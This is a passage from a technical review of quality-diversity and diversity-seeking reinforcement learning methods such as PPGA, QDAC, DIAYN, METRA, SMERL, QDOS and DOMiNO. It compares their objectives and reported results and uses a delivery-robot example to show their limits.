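*MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (2023) adds a target descriptor to the critic's inputs, so the gradient can move a policy towards a chosen kind of behaviour. The follow-up, *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also uses the policy trained with this critic to generate candidates for chosen cells.

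Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence, or PPGA, estimates a separate gradient for every descriptor. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, keep one central policy and create new candidates around it:

θ′ = θ + c₀∇f + c₁∇m₁ + c₂∇m₂

Here θ is the central policy's list of parameters, ∇f is the direction that raises the return, and ∇m₁ and ∇m₂ are the directions that raise the two descriptors. If the descriptors are the contact times of the left and right foot, the coefficients (1, 0.5, −0.5) should produce a policy that moves faster, uses its left foot more and uses its right foot less. PPGA draws many sets of coefficients at random, files the resulting policies, and learns which sets improve the archive most. It then moves the central policy towards less explored cells and starts again.

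Contact time is measured over a whole episode, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, so Batra and colleagues give a reward of 1 at each step when the foot is on the ground. They report that on a simulated humanoid, the best policy scored four times as high as the best from earlier quality-diversity methods and as high as PPO, the ordinary algorithm that PPGA builds on. The archive shows how the humanoid's speed varies with its gait. In one fast gait it jumps forward, with its left foot on the ground 30% of the time and its right foot 22%.

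Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic, or QDAC, trains a single policy that takes the desired behaviour z as an extra input. Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, state the problem as follows:

maximise the return, subject to ‖ψ(z) − z‖ ≤ δ

where ψ(z) stands for the policy's expected features when its input is z, and δ is the largest error that the designer accepts. With foot contact as the feature, z = (0.1, 0.6) asks a two-legged robot to keep its first foot on the ground 10% of the time and its second 60%, and to run as well as it can within that limit.

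QDAC has one critic for the return and another for the expected features. In training, the policy maximises

(1 − λ) × estimated return − λ × estimated distance from z

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state and on z. When the policy misses the requested behaviour by more than δ, λ rises and accuracy counts for more. When the error is within δ, λ falls and the return counts for more. This is useful when the requested behaviour conflicts with the reward, for instance when z specifies backward motion and the reward favours forward motion.

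Grillotti and colleagues tested QDAC on six tasks with a simulated walker, ant and humanoid. The features were foot contact, velocity, jump height or body angle, depending on the task. The researchers report that QDAC produced 15% more diverse behaviours and achieved 38% higher performance than the other methods they tried.

### The structure-conditioned method of 2026

All these methods give every policy in a collection the same network layout. *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varies the layout. Its method, SV-QD-RL, uses "branches", each containing a policy network, a mask that switches off some of that network's hidden neurons, its own critic, and a memory of experience that suits the mask. Two branches can improve in different directions under the same reward because their critics have learned from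 different experience.

A new branch enters the archive if its behaviour, the share of the network that its mask removes, or its critic's estimates differ enough from those of its nearest neighbour. It also enters if its overall score is higher than that neighbour's. However, Zuo and colleagues compare the final collections with those of other methods by behaviour alone, using a 50-by-50 grid of average speed and foot contact.

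They trained SV-QD-RL and seven other methods for a million simulation steps each, with five repetitions. The table shows four of the eight methods.

| Robot and measure | MAP-Elites | PGA-MAP-Elites | QDAC | SV-QD-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, coverage | 2.9% | 7.4% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| Hopper, best return | 1,117 | 3,408 | 333 | 3,634 |
| HalfCheetah, coverage | 4.4% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 25.4% |
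| HalfCheetah, best return | 3,853 | 2,574 | 2,653 | 13,326 |
| Walker2d, coverage | 4.4% | 11.6% | 24.9% | 31.5% |
| Walker2d, best return | 1,338 | 2,574 | 1,916 | 4,548 |
| Ant, coverage | 8.6% | 10.3% | 6.6% | 24.8% |
| Ant, best return | 581 | 1,512 | 994 | 5,171 |

SV-QD-RL leads in every row, but the size of its lead may be unreliable. PGA-MAP-Elites has the same best return, with the same spread between repetitions, on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. These are different robots, so one of the entries is probably a copying error. The QD-scores that Zuo and colleagues report are also inconsistent with their other figures. On Hopper, SV-QD-RL fills 406 cells with an average return of 1,719, for a total of about 698,000, but its reported QD-score is 362,000.

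The training budget of a million simulation steps matters more. Flageat and colleagues allowed each algorithm up to a thousand times as much experience, running a million policies for up to 1,000 steps each. If runs last 1,000 steps, a million steps are enough to try only about 1,000 policies, so MAP-Elites could not have filled most of the grid's 2,500 cells. SV-QD-RL uses the same number of steps but compensates with computation, making up to 20,000 updates to each selected branch. The comparison favours methods that learn a lot from little experience. That is an advantage when experience is hard to collect, but the comparison doesn't show what the older methods achieve with more training.

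High coverage doesn't guarantee competent policies. On Hopper, QDAC covers almost twice as many cells as PGA-MAP-Elites, but its best policy gets only a tenth of the return. Even in SV-QD-RL's archives, the average return is only between 30% and 47% of the best, depending on the robot. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the reward increases with speed and speed is also a descriptor, so the cells for slow movement can't contain high returns. Not all the policies in an archive with 406 occupied cells are near-optimal, and a person choosing among them may find only a few that clear a threshold such as α = 0.9.

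Zuo and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, on Hopper only, to see what each contributed. When all branches shared one critic, the average return fell from 1,719 to 429. When the masks were removed instead, the average return fell to 682 and coverage dropped to 11.2%.

### Choosing a gait after damage

The best-known use of such an archive is to help a robot recover from damage. In 2015 Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret published *Robots that can adapt like animals* in *Nature*. As Zuo and colleagues summarise it, MAP-Elites built a repertoire of behaviours in advance, and the robot used it to adapt quickly after damage. Contact time for each foot is a natural descriptor here because, if a leg breaks, the gait with the highest return may fail while a gait that hardly uses that leg may still work.

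As in Zahavy and colleagues' tests with an altered walker, a machine chose by measured performance, so the experiment doesn't show how a person would choose.

Zuo and colleagues' second test has the same limitation. They froze each collection, searched it for a policy with a given speed and foot contact, and allowed one backup attempt if the first policy failed. On Hopper, the full version of SV-QD-RL succeeded every time. Their work is partly motivated by requirements that are missing from the reward and become relevant only after training, which is very close to the vase problem. In the test, however, each requirement was a range of values for descriptors that the designers had already chosen, so the test could not include a requirement that nobody had foreseen.

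### Does the search need explicit diversity?

Boldi and Spector question whether a search needs explicit diversity when the varied candidates serve only as stepping stones to one good solution. They exclude the other use of quality-diversity search, producing a large collection for its own sake.

One criticism of quality-diversity research is that its comparisons are unfair. Researchers usually test quality-diversity algorithms against an algorithm that maximises a single number. The quality-diversity algorithm also receives the descriptors, so it may win because it has more information rather than because it preserves variety. A fairer comparison would be with an algorithm that receives similar information as several separate objectives. Candidates that are good at different objectives tend to behave differently, so such an algorithm may maintain variety without measuring it.

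Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) tested this in *Objectives Are All You Need*. They split the reward into separate objectives according to where the agent earned it, and chose each parent by lexicase selection. This method shuffles the objectives into a random order and keeps only the candidates that are best on the first. It then keeps the best of those on the next, and continues until one candidate is left or the objectives run out. Because the objectives are reshuffled for each choice, a candidate that excels in one part of the task can become a parent even if its total reward is low.

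One task was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares without repeating any. A tour that misses one square may look nothing like a complete tour, which makes the task deceptive. Boldi and colleagues divided the board into 4, 16 or 64 regions and used the number of visited squares in each region as an objective for lexicase selection. For MAP-Elites, the descriptor was the square where the tour ended. With the same number of evaluations, lexicase selection with 16 or 64 objectives found longer tours than MAP-Elites.

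Lexicase selection and MAP-Elites both reached the goal in a deceptive maze, but lexicase selection got there sooner. It also had the higher QD-score in both tasks, even though it never used the behaviour descriptors to select parents.

In a third task, the goal was variety itself, measured by reaching as many places in a maze as possible with little energy. Lexicase selection with 64 regions again had a higher QD-score than MAP-Elites. But the regions gave it almost the same information as the descriptor, which was the robot's final position. When Boldi and colleagues split the reward by time instead, the method still did well in the deceptive maze but explored much less of the maze in this third task. They conclude that a designer who wants particular kinds of variety should choose the objectives with those kinds in mind.

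The experiment therefore weakens the case for quality-diversity search as a way to solve a single problem, at least in two small domains with ten repetitions each. It has less bearing on giving people options. Boldi and colleagues had to store the candidates from lexicase selection in a MAP-Elites archive, with cells defined by descriptors, even to measure how varied they were.

The delivery robot example shows another difficulty. Suppose the designer splits the time penalty into seconds spent on the left side of the building and seconds spent on the right. All three policies earn the same delivery bonus.

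| Policy | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| A, around the vase | −12 | 0 |
| B, right-hand route | 0 | −13 |
| C, through the vase | −10 | 0 |

If the left side comes first in the shuffle, lexicase selection picks B. If the right side comes first, A and C tie, and C wins on the left side. Selection never picks A, because A never beats C on anything the reward measures. MAP-Elites can keep A only if the designer chose descriptors that put A and C in different cells.

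## Skill discovery: learning distinguishable behaviours and requiring competence

MAP-Elites and its relatives need behaviour descriptors, which a designer usually has to choose, but skill discovery can work without them. It trains a second network to identify which of several behaviours an agent is carrying out from the states the agent visits, and it rewards the agent for making its behaviour easy to identify. The earliest methods ignored the task reward, so they found behaviours that differed from one another but often failed at any given task, and later methods also require competence.

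### One policy, many behaviours

Skill discovery normally trains a single network for all its policies, whereas an archive stores separate network weights for each one. The network, π(a | s, z), takes the state s and a code z as inputs. The code can be a whole number, for example from 1 to 50, or a short list of real numbers. The training program draws a code at random at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. If the network sends the delivery robot left when z = 1 and right when z = 2, it has learned two skills.

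QDAC's extra input describes a desired behaviour, whereas a skill's code has no meaning before training. Without a further incentive, all 50 codes might produce the same behaviour.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) rewards an agent for learning distinguishable behaviours. If an agent has three codes, one that always leads to state X and two that always lead to state Y, it has only two distinct options by the paper's definition. The method tries to increase that number by training a network to infer the code from the starting and final states, and rewarding the policy when the inference is correct. On average, the reward equals the logarithm of the number of options the network can distinguish.

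The method was tested on a grid where, after each step, a random push moved the agent with probability 0.2. The agent learned to use its 30 codes to reach different parts of the grid. The highest possible reward was log 30, about 3.4.

This reward can discourage exploration. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) explains that when the agent enters a new state, the inference network has not yet learned to associate that state with the code that led there. The network therefore gives the code a low probability, and the agent receives a low reward. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) found that in a variant that represents options implicitly, randomness in the environment also biases the reward and leads to worse solutions.

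### From mutual information to a reward

The best-known method of this kind is DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, applied to simulated robots. It starts from the mutual information between states S and codes Z:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H(Z) is the entropy of the codes, a measure of how uncertain the code is before anyone sees the agent. H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing one state. The difference is large when there are many codes and a single state reveals which one is in use. Writing both entropies as averages gives

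I(S; Z) = E[log p(z | s) − log p(z)]

where E averages over codes and the states visited under them. The designer fixes p(z), the probability of drawing each code. The other probability, p(z | s), is difficult to calculate because it depends on how often every skill visits every state. DIAYN estimates it with a network called the discriminator, which takes a state and outputs a probability q(z | s) for each code. Replacing p with q can only lower the average, because the average of log p(z | s) − log q(z | s) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Therefore

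I(S; Z) ≥ E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)]

The quantity inside the brackets becomes the agent's reward at each step:

r(s, z) = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Suppose there are four equally likely skills, so p(z) = 0.25 for each. When the robot enters a new state while using skill 3, its reward depends on the probability that the discriminator gives to skill 3 in that state.

| Probability given to the skill in use | Reward |
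|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.61 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.38 |
| 1.00 | 1.39 |

A probability of 0.25 is no better than chance, so the reward is zero. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of log(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.28. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to visit high-reward states more often, while the discriminator trains on the new states. If skill 3 happens to drift slightly left, the discriminator starts to associate the left with skill 3, and skill 3 is then rewarded for moving further left.

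DIAYN differs from Variational Intrinsic Control in three ways. Its discriminator examines every state rather than only the last, it keeps all the codes equally likely, and it adds a bonus for choosing actions at random. Equal probabilities were important. When Eysenbach and colleagues let the program learn the codes' probabilities, p(z), it drew the more distinctive skills more often and so trained them more, and the effective number of skills fell to about a tenth.

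With no task reward, DIAYN taught a simulated half-cheetah to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. It also taught a simulated one-legged hopper to balance, hop and dive.

### Distinguishable skills can be nearly identical

Once the discriminator assigns a high probability to the correct skill, making the skills more different adds almost nothing to the reward. In the example with four skills, raising that probability from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.11, and the reward cannot exceed 1.39. Four robots parked 10 centimetres apart can get as much reward as four robots in the corners of the building, as long as the discriminator can separate their positions.

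Eysenbach and colleagues prove that two skills on a square grid reach the maximum mutual information if each stays in its own half. The proof requires only that the skills never share a state. Two skills that sit still in neighbouring squares would therefore also reach the maximum.

DIAYN's bonus for random actions is meant to prevent this. A skill that moves randomly must keep well away from the others, or it will stray into states where the discriminator confuses them. In a test with a point moving inside a box, a larger bonus spread the skills over more of the space, but too large a bonus made them hard to distinguish. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) argues that methods based on mutual information still often produce simple, static behaviours that cover little of the environment.

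DIAYN could learn to steer around the vase with one code and smash it with another. If the state records whether the vase is broken, a skill that breaks it is easy to recognise, because the vase stays broken for the rest of the episode. But the discriminator's reward is no higher for this difference than for two slightly different parking spots. The designer can guide the search by giving the discriminator only part of the state, as Eysenbach and colleagues did with the centre of mass of a four-legged ant, but this amounts to choosing a behaviour descriptor again.

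### Rewarding distance

METRA rewards skills for moving far apart. It learns a function φ that turns each state into a short list of numbers, and it gives the agent a reward of

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

for moving from state s to state s′. The code z now acts as a direction in the space of these numbers. The rewards over an episode add up to (φ(final state) − φ(first state)) · z, so the agent earns more the further it travels in the direction of its code.

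METRA also trains φ to increase these rewards, so φ could inflate them by multiplying all its outputs by 1,000. To prevent this, METRA requires φ to change by at most 1 between states one step apart. The distance between two states in φ then never exceeds the smallest number of steps between them, called the temporal distance. Suppose φ gives the delivery robot's position in steps, and one code means "east". Ending one step east earns a total of 1, and ending twelve steps east earns 12. Under DIAYN, these two behaviours could be equally distinguishable and receive the same reward per step.

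Earlier methods measured the straight-line distance between states. This means little when the state is a camera image, because a small movement can change many pixels. Temporal distance depends only on how the environment works.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments, mostly with eight repetitions. In three of the environments, the agent received only camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. METRA was the only method that learned from images to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around in varied ways. It also had the best coverage in most environments. When a second policy learned to solve five new tasks by combining the finished skills, METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results on all of them. The image-based walking tests used coloured floors so that the agent could work out its position, which helps a method that depends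 on recognising places.

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) dispute the explanation for METRA's success. They show that METRA's method of training φ is close to maximising a lower bound on mutual information. Its reward for the policy combines a mutual-information term with a term that encourages exploration. They also point out that, in practice, METRA limits the change in φ between neighbouring states only on average, not for every pair. Their simpler method, contrastive successor features, keeps the mutual-information framework and performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. It may therefore be possible to get widely separated skills without an explicit distance, provided the reward encourages exploration.

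Temporal distance also has a weakness in the vase example. Policies A and C both leave the robot at the door, but the vase is intact after A and broken after C. To get from A's outcome to C's, the robot would have to drive back, hit the vase and return to the door. It can't get from C's outcome to A's in any number of steps. METRA's distance is the same in both directions, so it can't exceed the number of steps in the shorter direction, which here is the round trip to the vase. A long drive down an empty corridor could therefore count for more than a broken vase. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a symmetric distance could be too restrictive in environments where actions are hard to reverse.

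### Skills that fail at the task

Neither DIAYN nor METRA uses a task reward, so any competence at a particular task is accidental. Eysenbach and colleagues scored DIAYN's skills on benchmark rewards the agent had never received. On the hopper, skills that hopped or stood for a whole episode earned at least 1,000, comparable to the low end of the 1,000 to 3,000 that ordinary algorithms reach. Other hopper skills fell over immediately and earned less than 100.

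The ant did worse. Its benchmark rewards running straight ahead, but most of its skills made it move in arcs. No skill scored more than 1,000, and an untrained ant that did nothing scored nearly that much because the benchmark gives a bonus for survival.

Eysenbach and colleagues automatically pick the skill with the highest task reward and train it further, but this produces one competent policy rather than several. They also suggest that people could choose among the learned skills, and later work on human preferences takes up this idea. Someone choosing among the hopper's skills would have to look through many in which it falls over.

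### SMERL: a diversity reward above a minimum return

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, added a requirement of competence. Their method, SMERL (Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning), maximises the mutual information between codes and trajectories on the condition that every skill has a return of at least R* − ε. Here R* is the best return and ε is the loss that the designer accepts. In practice, the reward at each step is

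r_total = r_task + β × r_diversity if the return is at least R* − ε

r_total = r_task otherwise

where r_diversity is DIAYN's reward and β is its weight. To estimate R*, Kumar and colleagues first trained an ordinary agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In their robot experiments they set ε to 10% of that agent's return and β to 10.

For the delivery robot, R* is 100 and the floor is 90. A skill that takes 25 seconds has a return of 85, so it receives only the task reward until its time falls to 20 seconds. Above the floor, with four skills and a discriminator probability of 0.9, each step adds 12.8 points for diversity, while each second subtracts only one point. A recognisable skill would therefore get more total reward by slowing down until its return fell to 90.

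Kumar and colleagues designed SMERL to cope with changes in the environment after training. In a simple navigation task, its six skills took clearly different paths to the goal, while nearly all of the ordinary agent's paths were straight lines. They then trained five skills for each of three simulated robots: a half-cheetah, a walker and a hopper. The tests added an obstacle, pushed a joint for a few steps, or disabled some motors. In each changed environment, a program ran every skill once, kept the one with the highest return and ran it five more times.

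SMERL matched or beat SAC on average over three repetitions in every kind of test, whether SAC trained one policy or five. Simply adding DIAYN's reward to the task reward worked less consistently, although it beat SMERL when the walker's motors failed. With large enough changes, every method failed in most tests.

Kumar and colleagues report the returns of all five half-cheetah skills from one training run. The returns are negative because the reward is minus the distance to a goal, so values closer to zero are better.

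| Force on the joint | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in training) | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 |
| 100 | −88.9 | −92.8 | −87.5 | −107.8 | −83.8 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1,238.7 | −424.1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1,196.3 | −669.5 |
| 900 | −1,249.3 | −1,238.3 | −1,425.1 | −1,264.4 | −1,282.5 |

Skill 5 is best under the original conditions but second worst at a force of 300, where skill 1 loses about half as much as skill 5. At a force of 500, skill 3 is best, although it was the worst in training. A collection restricted to strictly near-optimal policies would have excluded it.

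The table also suggests that SMERL doesn't guarantee that every skill meets the return floor it sets. If R* was close to skill 5's return, a 10% margin would put the floor at about −80, and only skills 4 and 5 would meet it. A skill below the floor loses its diversity reward but stays in the collection. In the obstacle tests from the same run, skill 5 did best at every height, so having the other four skills didn't help.

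There are two reasons for caution about the comparison. First, Kumar and colleagues chose ε and β by testing on the half-cheetah with an obstacle, which is also one of their test conditions, and they found that performance was sensitive to ε. Second, their theory covers only changes for which the new best policy was already within ε of the best in the original environment, and its guarantee requires at least as many codes as near-optimal policies, which could be far more than five.

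A program picked the policy by its return, as in Zahavy and colleagues' tests, so these results don't show how a person would choose. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reward function limits how well the method works.

*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022) compared four skill-discovery methods with four quality-diversity methods. The skill-discovery methods were two versions of SMERL and two that simply added a diversity reward to the task reward. The quality-diversity methods included MAP-Elites and PGA-MAP-Elites. The tests measured diversity, adaptation to changed environments, and usefulness as building blocks for harder tasks. The quality-diversity methods did as well as the skill-discovery methods or better and were less sensitive to their settings, but no method was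 best in every case. Plain DIAYN did so much worse than DIAYN with a task reward that the paper puts its results in an appendix.

The researchers gave the methods equal computing time rather than equal experience, which suits quality-diversity search because it sometimes needs a hundred times as many interactions with the environment. They also measured diversity with a grid of behaviour descriptors, a tool from the quality-diversity field itself. One of the researchers, Antoine Cully, helped invent PGA-MAP-Elites.

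### Extracting skills from recorded data

A hospital or factory may have years of records but no safe way to let an agent experiment. Offline reinforcement learning trains only on such records. DiveOff, which Takayuki Osa and Tatsuya Harada published in 2024, is designed to find several solutions to one task from a fixed dataset. It maximises the mutual information between codes and trajectories and aims to keep solution quality high.

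*Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Anakewat, Osa and Harada, August 2026) introduces QDOS, a method that builds on DiveOff to handle data mixing good behaviour with failed attempts and noise. Earlier methods, such as SUPE, learn to reproduce every part of the data equally well, so some of their skills reproduce the failures.

QDOS cuts the recorded trajectories into segments of 20 steps. It estimates each segment's advantage A, which is how much better the segment is than expected from its starting state, and weights the segment in proportion to exp(A / λ). The designer chooses λ, and a smaller λ favours good segments more strongly. An encoder network compresses each segment into a code of eight numbers, and a policy learns to reproduce the segment's actions from the code and the current state. Segments with higher weights count more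 in this training.

To keep the codes distinct, QDOS also draws random codes, generates short runs of the policy with them, and penalises the encoder's errors in recovering each code from its run. This error term also gives more weight to segments with a high advantage. QDOS then freezes the skills and trains a high-level policy in the live environment to choose a new code every 20 steps. This policy also learns from the old recordings, which QDOS labels with estimated codes and rewards.

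The table shows normalised scores on six simulated tasks, with the spread between repetitions. The two QDOS columns differ in the weight on diversity.

| Task | SUPE | QDOS, weight 0.2 | QDOS, weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant pushes a ball to a goal | 27 ± 31 | 73 ± 31 | 80 ± 10 |
| Ant in a large maze | 83 ± 21 | 86 ± 6 | 96 ± 6 |
| Humanoid in a maze | 97 ± 6 | 97 ± 6 | 100 ± 0 |
| Kitchen, mixed data | 85 ± 13 | 100 ± 0 | 83 ± 29 |
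| Kitchen, partial data | 83 ± 15 | 86 ± 25 | 83 ± 30 |
| Drawers and locks | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |

Only the ball-pushing task shows a large improvement. Most of the other differences are small compared with the spread, and the better diversity weight varies by task. Anakewat and colleagues say the table's figures come from three repetitions, but state elsewhere that all experiments used five. On two further datasets of clean demonstrations with cubes, which they describe as a failure case, reducing the diversity weight brought the results closer to SUPE's. They conclude that enforcing diversity matters less when the data is already good.

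The skills QDOS learns are fragments of a solution, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. Its high-level policy combines them into one solution, so a person has no set of complete solutions to compare. DiveOff is intended to find several whole solutions, which is closer to what a person would need.

Weighting by advantage also favours whatever the recorded reward favours. Suppose the delivery robot's records contain equal numbers of trips like A and trips like C. Swerving at the vase lowers the reward by two points, so the advantage of C's segment is two points higher than that of A's. With λ = 1, C's segment counts e², or about 7.4, times as much as A's. The weighting that filters out failed attempts would therefore also give less weight to careful ones.

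## Adding a diversity term or constraint to reinforcement learning

Several methods modify an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to produce varied policies. SMERL, for example, gives its skills a diversity reward only when their return is above a minimum. These methods usually produce between two and a few dozen policies, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in an archive. They differ mainly in how much return they allow a policy to lose for the sake of diversity.

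### A weighted sum

The simplest approach adds the two goals together. Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient, the method that Masood and Doshi-Velez used for their blood-pressure policies, maximises

return + c × D(π)

where D(π) is the squared MMD between the new policy's trajectories and those of the most similar earlier policy. The designer chooses the weight c. Sampled trajectories are enough to estimate how a change in the policy's parameters would affect D, so the method needs no model of the environment and works with any policy-gradient algorithm. Masood and Doshi-Velez used PPO.

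The method trains the first policy on the return alone and stores some of its trajectories. It then starts a second policy from random parameters and trains it on the sum. The third policy has to differ from both of the first two, and so on. Because D depends on the most similar earlier policy, a new policy that is far from the first but close to the second still gets a low D.

Masood and Doshi-Velez tested this on simple navigation tasks. In one, a point could reach any of four goals placed symmetrically around it, and four policies together reached all four. Another had two goals, one nearer than the other, and two policies found both. A third had a barrier between the start and the goal, with an equally good route around each side. The method found both routes, but ten independent runs of PPO found only one, and many of those runs never reached the goal. On the other tasks, ten independent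 runs also found the intended solutions, so the method's only advantage was needing fewer runs.

Two rival methods produced more varied trajectories but much lower returns. One spread out the policies' parameters, and the other encouraged random actions. Masood and Doshi-Velez conclude that diversity matters only among policies above some quality threshold, although their objective contains no such threshold.

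### The intensive-care test

The clinical test used records of 9,860 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, all with at least one low blood-pressure reading. Every 30 minutes, a policy chooses one of six dose levels for fluids and one of six for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. That makes 36 possible actions.

Nobody could run new policies on these patients, so Masood and Doshi-Velez replaced both parts of the objective. Instead of the return, they maximised the total probability that a policy gives to the recorded courses of treatment, which favours policies that act like the clinicians. For diversity, they compared the probabilities that different policies give to the same records. (As printed, the formula adds a similarity, which would reward policies for being alike. This is probably a slip in the notation.)

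They then estimated each policy's value by importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded stays in which the clinicians did what the policy would probably have done. This gave the values reported earlier, about 9.33 for the four policies and 9.29 for the clinicians. With this kind of estimate, a difference of 0.04 is too small to show that the policies are better, and similar values are unsurprising because the policies were trained to imitate the clinicians.

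Masood and Doshi-Velez plotted the policies' recommendations for one patient's whole stay. The first policy almost always chose a low vasopressor dose with a medium amount of fluid. Two others gave some probability to medium and high vasopressor doses. Masood and Doshi-Velez propose showing such a collection to clinicians for review, but they did not test whether this improves clinicians' choices.

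### Why a fixed weight is hard to choose

Masood and Doshi-Velez set c = 1 in all their experiments and suggest that tuning it might improve the results. The right value depends on the units of both terms. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD can't exceed 2, so if c = 1 and the first term is the plain return, the delivery robot would give up at most two points of return to behave differently.

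A distance without an upper limit causes another problem. Suppose policy C is already in the set, diversity is the squared difference in delivery time, and the robot may take at most 60 seconds. A policy that takes x seconds longer than C then has a total score of

100 − x + c × x²

The best choice is x = 0 for any c below 0.02 and x = 50 for any c above it. The first is as fast as C and no different from it, while the second is the slowest trip allowed, with a return of 50. No value of c makes an intermediate x the best choice. A designer willing to lose ten points can't get that result by adjusting c, but can require a return of at least 90.

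Zahavy and colleagues saw a similar result in simulation. They trained sets of ten policies for a standing walker and varied the weight on the return. The sets jumped abruptly between high diversity with poor returns and high returns with little diversity. They also point out that, in general, no fixed weight makes optimizing the sum equivalent to solving the problem with a minimum return.

*Learning Novel Policies For Tasks* (2019) computes one direction of parameter change that raises the task reward and another that raises novelty, and tries to follow both. It measures novelty by passing the policy's recent history through an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input.

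### A minimum return

The alternative is to fix the loss of return in advance:

maximise the diversity of π₁, …, πₙ, subject to v(πᵢ) ≥ α v* for every i

*Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* solves this one policy at a time. The first policy maximises the task reward, and its value becomes the estimate of v*. Each later policy maximises a diversity reward while keeping its value above α v*. One of the proposed diversity rewards is

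r_d(s) = minₖ (−ψₖ · φ(s))

where φ(s) is the list of features of the current state, and ψₖ holds the expected features of earlier policy k. The reward is low in states that resemble what some earlier policy usually does.

Suppose the features record only whether the delivery robot is on the left or the right, and the set contains C, with expected features (1, 0). Each step on the left earns −1 and each step on the right earns 0, so the next policy goes right, as B does. Once B is in the set, a step on either side earns −1, so the reward provides no incentive for a third policy to choose one side over the other or to steer around the vase.

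Another version compares the new policy with the average of the earlier policies' features instead of with the most similar earlier policy. If features can be negative, two earlier policies with opposite features cancel out in the average, so this version doesn't stop the new policy from copying either one.

The same paper explains why two older kinds of reward may fail to produce variety. Rewarding distinguishable skills, as DIAYN does, means maximising a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl. An algorithm that climbs from the bottom stops at whichever part of the rim it reaches first, even if another part is higher. The other kind rewards a set of policies for containing a good one for the worst possible reward function. If policies may act randomly, one policy can achieve the best possible score, so the algorithm need not add a second.

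To enforce the minimum return, the method uses a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. The agent receives

r = σ(λ) × r_task + (1 − σ(λ)) × r_d

where σ converts the multiplier λ into a number between 0 and 1. If the policy's recent return is below α v*, λ rises and the task reward counts for more. If the return is above the minimum, λ falls and diversity counts for more. Near the limit the two pressures should balance, and the designer never has to guess the weight.

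With α = 0.9, the method found several ways for a simulated dog to stand on three legs. Without a diversity reward, repeated training always produced a dog standing on all fours. In the two-legged walker tasks, all but one of the policies met the minimum return. The researchers judged diversity by watching videos and deliberately reported no diversity score, so these results show that the method can work but don't show how well it compares with others.

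The paper also suggests a use for engineers who want a robot to walk in a particular way. They often train a policy, dislike the gait, adjust the reward and start again. A set of policies would give them several gaits to choose from in each round, though the paper doesn't test this with engineers.

### DOMiNO: policies that repel one another

DOMiNO, by Zahavy and colleagues, trains the whole set at once. One network represents all n policies and takes the policy's number as an extra input. As in the 2021 method, the first policy receives only the task reward. Each of the others has its own Lagrange multiplier and a diversity reward of

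r_d(s, a) = φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

where j is the policy whose expected features are closest to those of policy i. This is the gradient of the squared distance between them, so following it pushes each policy away from its nearest neighbour.

Suppose one robot policy spends 60% of its time on the left and 40% on the right, and another divides its time equally. The difference in expected features is (0.1, −0.1). The first policy receives 0.1 for each step on the left and −0.1 for each step on the right, and the second receives the reverse. The rewards grow as the policies separate, reaching 1 per step for each policy when one is always on the left and the other always on the right.

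This repulsion never stops, so the policies keep moving apart until the minimum return holds them back. A second version multiplies the reward by

1 − (ℓ / ℓ₀)³

where ℓ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ is a distance that the designer chooses. At half the chosen distance, 87.5% of the repulsion remains. At the chosen distance the diversity reward is zero, and the policy can concentrate on its task. Beyond that distance the factor is negative and pulls the policies back together. Zahavy and colleagues borrowed the idea from van der Waals forces, which attract atoms at a distance and repel them close up.

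They varied α and the number of policies on the standing task, with five repetitions of each setting. Lowering α reduced the returns and increased the diversity for every set size. The return depended almost entirely on α rather than on the number of policies, which suggests that the constraint worked as intended. Neighbouring policies were closer together in larger sets. With the attraction–repulsion reward, a designer could use α to control the return and ℓ₀ to control the diversity almost independently.

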